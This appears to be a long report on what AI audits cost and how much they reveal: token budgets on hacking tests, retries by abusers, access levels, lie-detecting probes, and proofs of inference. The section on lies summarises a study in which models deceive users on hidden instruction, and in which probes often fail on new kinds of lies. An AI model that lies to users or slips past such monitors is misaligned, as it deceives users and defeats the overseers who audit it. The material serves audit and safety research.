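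Running each task only once can badly overstate an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, an agent's score dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, of tasks. The actual 25% is far higher, so the agent must succeed reliably on some tasks and mostly by luck on others, a difference that a single run per task can't reveal.

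Repeats matter even more when an auditor is looking for something rare. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, five attempts find it only 23% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 59 attempts. Those 59 attempts cost almost nothing on a single-question test, but about $9,900 at Zero Energy's median price, for one task and one model.

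### Shorter tests and shared logs

Evaluators can shorten some tests drastically. HELM, a large collection of question sets from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to the Hugging Face article, Perlitz and colleagues later cut its compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks cut a 14,000-question test of general knowledge to 100 questions and could still estimate the full score to within about 2%.

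This works because most questions in a large set barely distinguish one model from another. Nearly all models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. In test theory, the amount of information a question provides about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.25 for a question a model gets right half the time, but about 0.05 for one it gets right 95% of the time. A hundred well-chosen questions can therefore provide much of the information that thousands would.

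Agent tests don't shrink nearly as much. They often have only 50 to 300 tasks, each attempt is long and its result partly random, and a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent finds hard. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which the coalition reports as a saving of 2 to 3.5 times (the percentages give 1.8 to 3.3). With the best selection method for each benchmark, the shortened tests still ranked 90% of agent pairs correctly on scaffolds that had not been used to select the tasks. They were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score.

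The filter throws out the hardest tasks, which is a serious drawback for a safety audit. Nearly every agent fails these tasks, so they add mostly noise to a ranking, but an auditor needs them to find out whether a new model can do something no earlier model could. Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. The method also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full test before it becomes reliable.

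Evaluators can hardly shrink tests that require training models. In The Well, they train a model on a dataset and then test it, and halving the training produces a different, worse model. They can drop datasets or shorten the training, but then they measure something narrower. One alternative is to do all the training once and publish the results as a table for others to look up. NAS-Bench-101, a test of methods for designing neural networks, did this, and the training took the equivalent of more than 100 years on a single Google AI chip.

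Sharing results saves money on every kind of test. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping runs of the same model, and most publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for detailed results and software that converts the logs of popular testing tools into it. With a full log, the next group can see which tasks the agent failed and how, and can spend its money on new tests. Ndzomga's study depended on the results that the leaderboard and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, publish for every task and agent.

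The coalition argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the shortening methods combined. This claim seems optimistic for agent tests, where using each result twice saves half the money and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much, but it is more plausible for tests that involve training models. Logs go out of date with each new model, and an auditor who relies on a developer's logs gives up some independence. Logs are most useful for studying older models and checking other people's claims, and least useful in the weeks before a launch.

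### How much the token budget changes the result

Evaluators can also save money by stopping each attempt early. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit while still making progress counts as failing. Until late 2025 this rarely mattered, because models lost track of long tasks or repeated their mistakes, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reported that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual.

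In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work to other subjects. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model got ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts the software reported whether an answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The paper also uses data from two sets of hacking tests that AISI had run in a similar way.

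The team noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached the right answer. The result for any smaller budget then follows without another run:

success rate at budget t = share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens

An auditor who pays for one set of runs at 50 million tokens therefore also gets the results for 2.5 and 10 million. Runs at a small budget don't show the results at a larger one, so anyone who can afford a large budget should test at that budget and publish the whole curve of results against tokens.

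| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
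| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, and both of the large gains varied widely between models. Performance on the two software tests improved little because evaluators already give them big budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. Someone who ran them with 1 million tokens to save money would miss that improvement.

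On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. Longer thinking didn't help because the models had no tools and no way to check a medical answer. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts instead, and counting the best one, raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. But that gain requires someone who can pick the best of the ten answers, which a layperson asking for medical advice usually can't do.

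A model can check its own work on hacking tasks because an attack either opens the system or fails. AISI found that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed up to 50 million. The paper by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 tasks, and 8% of a set that size is about six tasks, which are probably among the hardest and most worrying.

The success rate on these tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points, so the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

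An auditor can tell from existing results whether a budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

remaining growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log10(2)

The growth rate is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a rate below 1 counts as nearly flat. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, its growth rate is 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10, so the test stopped too early. By this measure, all ten models in the hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens.

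Time limits have the same effect as token limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench in which agents got up to 32 times the normal time. With OpenAI's models, the Codex scaffold scored far higher than the Terminus-2 scaffold at the normal limit, mainly because Terminus-2 was slower and ran out of time. Extra time closed most of the gap.

More spending doesn't always help, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive security test with a defensive one, in which agents investigate an attack by searching logs. Success on the offensive test rose with spending. On the defensive test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some weaker runs, and extra money often went to more searches after an agent had already missed the crucial clue.

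### Longer tasks and "The Last Ones"

A small budget mostly cuts off long tasks. AISI compared the number of tokens that agents used on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute and millions on tasks that would take an hour, and a week's work would take billions. The relationship is loose, but it held even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to cause failures on tasks that would take a person roughly an hour or more.

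A small token budget distorts the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. AISI's version is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

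Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. With a trend 60% steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover somewhat different periods.

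The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026 AISI listed the longest task in this set at 12 hours, so 14 hours probably comes from extending a fitted curve. Two of the newest models at the time, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all the longest tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The tasks were too short for these models, so a bigger budget couldn't have revealed much more.

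AISI's simulated networks are longer tests. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates is around 20 hours of work for a human expert. No defenders respond to the attack. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 100 million, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A newer version of the model later completed it in 6 of 10.

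A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack. A tester with the full budget but only three attempts would have had about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of seeing the April version fail every time.

Token budgets that seemed ample in the spring were too small by the end of the year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Zero Energy is the harder successor to The Last Ones, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of those attempts would have failed.

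### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 96 hacking tasks and wants five attempts at each, or 480 attempts. The most tokens the test could use are:

96 × 5 × 2.5 million = 1.2 billion

96 × 5 × 50 million = 24 billion

At $2.30 per million, the average for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the smaller test could cost up to $2,760 and the larger one up to $55,200. Tests of single questions, like the audit of Kimi K3, cost far less.

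The bill would probably be much lower than the ceiling, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds, and some models stop early or start repeating themselves. AISI's hacking runs in March, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, the 480 attempts would cost $4,800. An auditor with $10,000 might well be able to run the larger test on models like those, but couldn't be sure of finishing it. The bill gets closer to the ceiling as the tasks get harder for the model.

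The auditor could save more by starting with the small limit and continuing only the attempts that hadn't succeeded. This needs software that can save an agent's state and resume it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes something similar, in which agents that stopped before using their 100 million tokens continued from where they had left off. Runs that long use up a compute budget quickly. With four agents and five sessions per problem, the study could cover only fourteen problems, which come to 28 billion tokens.

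### What a well-funded abuser could get

McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low-budget end of the curve shows what misusers with little money could do, and the high-budget end shows what richer ones could do. A score from a small budget is accurate enough for misusers with little money, but it is a mistake to apply it to richer ones as well.

A small test is likely to greatly understate what a model can do for an abuser when the model was still improving as the test's budget ran out and the abuser can recognise success. Hacking meets both conditions. An attacker can see whether an attack worked, much as some models in the study learned whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. A small test probably understates much less for a task like giving good medical advice, where the models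 had stopped improving and the user can't easily judge the answers.

An abuser with money can also just try again. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate may reflect a cost barrier more than a lack of ability, and proposes a different measure:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If a $10 attempt works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which is very little for an organised criminal group. A report that gives only the 5% success rate therefore sounds more reassuring than it should.

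However, an average success rate of 5% can mean that the model has a one-in-twenty chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Retrying helps an abuser only in the first case. In the second, the unsolved tasks need a longer attempt or a better model. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only by repeating each task and recording each task's results separately.

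Short attempts are also a poor substitute for long ones on tasks with many steps. On TerminalBench, splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts beat one long attempt only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. With a smaller total, none of the ten attempts got far enough. Someone with a large budget who wants to misuse a model would therefore do best to pay for long attempts first, then repeat them.

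AISI's tests may overstate the danger in some respects. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated networks had no security team to notice an intruder. A mistake in Zero Energy's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On a real network, every failed attempt uses tokens and also risks alerting someone. Irregular's measure fits criminals who attack many ordinary companies and need to breach only a few much better than it fits an attack on a single well-guarded target.

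An abuser also needs to spend less than an auditor, because the abuser needs only one success on one target. The auditor has to pay for many tasks, several attempts at each, and usually more than one model. Even an auditor with more money may therefore have less to spend on each attempt.

### Falling prices

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that the cost of getting any fixed level of ability from a model falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. An auditor who can't afford a large test today could presumably run it next year, so the problem might seem temporary.

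More recent estimates are close to the bottom of that range. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute the difference partly to their method, which counts the whole cost of running a benchmark. A new model may have a lower price per token but use far more tokens, which a comparison of token prices misses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates a factor of very roughly 5 to 10, and cautions that Epoch's earlier price data didn't account for reasoning models. In its example, a FrontierMath score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The later model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

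Even the slower rate is very fast, but it doesn't help auditors much because the price falls for abilities that models already have, while an auditor usually has to test the newest model on the hardest tasks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. An audit before a launch also can't wait for next year's prices.

Falling prices strengthen the case for large evaluation budgets, because abusers pay less too. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens makes an attempt up to 20 times as expensive. If prices fall tenfold a year, it will take about 16 months for the larger attempt to cost what the smaller one does now, or about 22 months if they fall fivefold a year. A test at 50 million tokens therefore also roughly forecasts what people with little money will be able to do in a year or two, which a test at 2.5 million does not. Cottier concludes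 that thorough evaluations may cost millions of dollars a year, but that without them it will be hard to foresee what cheap models will soon make possible.

The fall in price could slow. Epoch AI notes that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good agent, however well its developer trains it. Small models that learn from larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured fall in price may overstate the real one.

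In AISI's tests, the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Willison, OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for new input and output and by 60% for cached input. Those cuts alone would have lowered the cost to between $172 and $343, depending on how much of the bill was for cached text, so the newer model must also have needed fewer tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

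## What computing power can and cannot replace in an audit

The evaluations priced so far use only a model's outputs. A developer that refuses deeper access can tell an auditor to run more of these evaluations instead. Whether that is a fair offer depends on how much an auditor can learn from outputs alone.

Academics disagree about how much access an audit needs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It lets the auditor choose the inputs and repeat queries easily, without knowing how the model works. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than this. Both can be right, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to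 match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the developer gives auditors the same model as everyone else and passes on its answers unaltered.

In their November 2026 study, Goyal, Cen and colleagues varied an auditor's access, number of queries and compute. They measured how much each helped and looked for combinations that worked equally well.

### How the study works

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network called a probe. It receives whatever the chosen level of access reveals, such as a model's answer or the activity of one of its layers, and makes a judgement, for example that the answer is a lie. The researchers train a probe for every combination of the three resources and score it on examples that it never saw in training. They repeat each combination 64 times with different random choices. The result is a function

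P(access, queries, probe size) = best audit quality found

They then draw lines through the combinations with equal P, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects a combination with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, access and queries can substitute for each other. If a line runs parallel to the probe-size axis, a bigger probe doesn't improve the audit.

P is a lower bound, because a cleverer method might do better with the same resources. To compute P, the researchers also needed every level of access and the right answers. An auditor in a dispute with a developer has neither, so such maps are useful mainly for deciding in advance what auditors should get.

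### Fairness gaps

The first experiment measured discrimination as a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a loan model, this could be the difference between the shares of men and women it would approve. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses.

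Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs.

The benefit of a large probe may partly come from the set-up. The probe's input grew with the number of queries, and some of the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer to process it. An auditor could also subtract one group's average from the other's, which takes no neural network at all. With m queries per group, the standard error of that estimate is at most

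√(0.5 ÷ m)

or 0.1 for 50 queries per group and 0.01 for 5,000. For this kind of audit, an auditor with an ordinary API and a modest budget has most of what they need.

### Manipulated answers

In the second experiment, the developer sometimes cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the model makes the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe has to classify a reported response as honest or dishonest. The team trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this experiment.

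They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. These averages include auditors who had a single query per model and did little better than chance. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries.

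The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary, so their raw scores were close to zero. An auditor who could see those scores caught nearly all of them. Matching the confidence removed that clue.

The classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to a language model. The failure at the lowest level of access is more general, because a plausible but false "yes" or "no" contains no sign that it belongs to another question, and an auditor with more compute still couldn't find one.

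### Lies

The third experiment used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and normally gets that statement right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC for three sets of resources.

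| Auditor's resources | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, plus one internal layer | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, plus one internal layer | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts didn't make up for one missing layer, but most of the difference comes from Qwen. The other three models average about 0.91 in both of the first two rows, and on Mistral the extra transcripts helped more than the layer did. An auditor can't know beforehand which case applies to a new model.

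Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. A developer nervous about revealing its whole model could therefore share only that one layer and still give auditors most of the benefit, at least for this task. Probe size mattered little, with a 25-fold increase adding at most 0.035. Even logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, did about as well as the best probe in almost every case.

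The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies. In one set, users stated a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing an answer it knew. In another, the model picked a wrong option from a multiple-choice list, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With all the tested layers and 3,000 transcripts, AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to an average of 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

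More transcripts made this slightly worse for probes that used internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie in the model's activity, rather than the lie itself. Their results for Llama fit this explanation, since its scores fell least on the set where some system prompts also told the model to lie. More of the same data can't fix this. An auditor needs examples of the kind of lie they are worried about, and those are hard to get for a model that lies without being told to.

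### The cost of running the audited model

In this study, "compute" means only the size of the probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters for each level of access and at most 30,000 in the lie experiment. The finding that compute matters little for detecting lies therefore applies only to the analysis. It does not cover running the model under audit, the step for which an auditor needs expensive hardware.

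The appendix reports that cost for the lie experiment. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB of memory at 16 bits, so the team split it across two 80 GB cards. Running the main set of about 21,000 transcripts through all four models took 2.4 GPU-hours, or $7 to $11 at the H100 rates of late 2026. Training the probes took 458 GPU-hours on smaller cards, but only because the team trained 71,680 of them to fill in its map, at less than half a minute each.

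The models were cheap to run because they only had to read finished replies of a sentence or two, which takes one pass. The team also averaged each layer's activity over the whole reply. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for may want to keep everything. For a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, stored at two bytes per number, that takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

or 1.3 TB per million tokens. The arithmetic for those million tokens takes about eight minutes on an H100 at 30% of its peak speed, at a cost of 40 to 60 cents. Six thousand answers of 1,000 tokens would fill almost 8 TB of disk. By contrast, one layer averaged over each of 3,000 replies takes 49 MB, which fits on a phone. Once an auditor can run the model at all, the amount of activity they keep affects the bill more than the size of their probe.

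### Training tools to read a model's activity

A probe finds only the patterns it was trained to find from labelled examples. Researchers who want to discover unexpected patterns often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes a layer's activity at each token as a combination of a few of them. It needs no labels, but it has to process far more text than a probe does.

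Training sparse autoencoders is affordable for small models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one H100 to train on 1.5 billion tokens, which costs $36 to $54. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes training autoencoders for single layers of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 million tokens and one card per model. Computing time varies a lot even between similar jobs. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 hours on the A100, the H100's predecessor, while one layer of a slightly smaller model took 352 hours on the same text.

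The formulas for running and training a model give a rough figure for a larger one. Suppose an auditor wants an autoencoder with 131,072 patterns, the number used in *Your LLM, Your Style*, for one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model. It has 2 × 131,072 × 8,192, or about 2.1 billion, parameters. For 500 million tokens:

running the model: 2 × 70 billion × 500 million = 7 × 10^19 operations

training the autoencoder: 6 × 2.1 billion × 500 million ≈ 6 × 10^18 operations

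At 30% of an H100's peak speed, this takes about 72 hours and costs $215 to $320. Most of that is the cost of running the audited model, which Goyal and colleagues leave out.

Covering every layer thoroughly costs much more. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of model activations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, so the project would cost at least $177,000 to $265,000 on rented H100s today.

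The team stored the activity because it wanted to train many autoencoders on the same data. It calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating it once. An auditor of the 70-billion-parameter model would face the same choice when collecting activity from all 80 layers over 8 billion tokens, the amount that Lieberum and colleagues used for many of their autoencoders. Running the model once and storing the results would take about $3,100 to $4,700 of GPU time, plus 10,500 TB of disk. Running it again for each layer would take up to 80 times as much GPU time, or about $250,000 to $380,000. Training the 80 autoencoders would add roughly $23,000 to $35,000 either way.

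Auditors can avoid most of this expense if someone has already trained sparse autoencoders for the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests free collections of them for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Reusing them takes some care. Qwen's collection leaves out unusually large activations, but the cut-off isn't stated, so the testers had to try three different ones. An auditor whose model has no such collection has to pay for the training, and if the model is closed, only the developer can do the training or allow it.

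Using more computing power also doesn't guarantee a better audit. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder was. A probe's score at least shows how often the probe is right on known cases.

### Inspecting a model on someone else's machines

An auditor can examine a model's internals without owning the GPUs that run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that keeps open-weight models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as reading one layer or changing its activity to see how the answer changes. The NNsight software turns the experiment into a list of operations, sends it to the service, and returns the results. Many researchers can use one loaded copy, so none of them pays for a machine that sits idle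 between experiments.

Such a service works best when the analysis also runs on its servers. Downloading the full activity for a million tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model would take almost three hours on a gigabit connection, while downloading the averaged activity for 3,000 replies (49 MB) would take less than a second.

The operator of a shared service can see what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor has to trust the operator to run the right version of the model and return the results unaltered. For an open-weight model, the auditor can check some of this by renting two 80 GB cards for an hour, at $6 to $9, and comparing a sample of the results. A shared service removes much of the hardware problem for open models, but it doesn't help with closed ones unless their developers agree to connect them.

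### Protected hardware

Protected hardware could make such an agreement easier. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. It also produces a signed record of the software it loaded, called an attestation, which outsiders can check. A developer and an auditor could put the weights and the tests into one such environment and let out only the results they had agreed on. This would keep the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer.

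This reduces speed only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with the right settings and 30% to 40% with the wrong ones. For training on eight chips, the loss was 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures, but the earlier measurements came from ETH Zurich and were also small.

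The delay comes mostly from communication. Each command that the main processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it is encrypted. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made the work take 2.41 times as long when the software sent the commands one by one, and 1.04 times as long when it bundled them in advance. An auditor who stops the model after every layer to read or change its activity may not be able to bundle commands, so protection could slow an inspection more than it slows ordinary use. For a job of 2.4 GPU-hours, doubling the time would add only about $10.

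Trust is the harder problem, because users have to rely on the chip maker's secret keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through things like timing, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's protected mode covers. This matters more to an auditor than to most cloud customers, because the developer being audited may control the building where the chips are. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. The attestation also only identifies the software, so someone still has to read the code to confirm that it runs the agreed tests.

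### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without anyone having to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights produce that output from that input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, so the provider's computation takes the place of the auditor's access to them. In principle, this solves the problem in Goyal and colleagues' second experiment, where auditors who saw only predictions couldn't tell an honest answer from a substituted one.

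*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research meeting, singles out one use for auditors, which is to check that the model now running is the one outsiders evaluated. If the developer has changed the model since, the evaluation may no longer apply.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. It handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó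 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. That is too much for every request, but an audit needs only a sample. Proofs for 59 randomly chosen past answers give a 95% chance of catching a provider that secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model. If each answer is 1,024 tokens long, all 59 proofs would take about nine minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar. The auditor needs no GPU, since checking a proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. The provider mustn't know in advance which answers the auditor will pick, and a refusal to prove one has to count as a failure.

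FlashProve can't yet do this for a normal chatbot. It supports only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens of context. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, while real services use floating-point numbers and some randomness. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that this version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, an honest 100-token answer from the 16-bit model would match at every position less than once in a thousand times. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard, which would accept more honest answers but presumably also some altered ones.

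Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole answers, including the random choices and the point where the model stops, with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. An auditor could use something like it to confirm that a third-party host runs the weights it advertises, which was in doubt in the audit of Kimi K3. But Solberg has tested it only on models of about 30 billion parameters, and the host would have to serve Sable's whole-number version of the model. On Qwen2.5-32B, that version's top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so auditors would have to test it separately, as they would any other compressed copy.

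Song's FlashProve-Next works with the floating-point arithmetic that services already use. It checks a random sample of the steps in each answer. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

By default, σ is 0.5 and k is 105 for each of three groups of steps, which makes that probability about 2^−105. With these settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 691 checks per group for the same certainty, or about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far more than half of the computation. In the main demonstration, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

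Even faster methods exist, but their guarantees are weaker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. The check assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces in their internal activity, and its proofs contain some of the model's weights.

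With any of these systems, the auditor also has to trust the software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the model is lying. To detect lies, an auditor needs the model's internal activity at one layer or a good collection of lies, and for a closed model only the developer can provide that activity.

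## Testing and investigating closed models on the developer's terms

Outsiders can test a closed model before its release only if the developer lets them. The developer picks the testers, decides when their access starts and ends, and sets a rate limit on how many tokens they can use per minute. The testers include government bodies such as AISI and non-profits such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do and what risks they pose.

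### Testing before a release

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that by July 2026 some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one API connection with other testers and quickly reach its cap. For a thorough test, the cap matters more than the price. The 480 hacking attempts in the earlier example could use up to 24 billion tokens. If the shared connection allowed a million tokens a minute and every token counted towards the cap, the attempts could take almost 17 days. To finish in five days, the tester would need 3.3 million tokens a minute around the clock, and only the developer can raise the cap.

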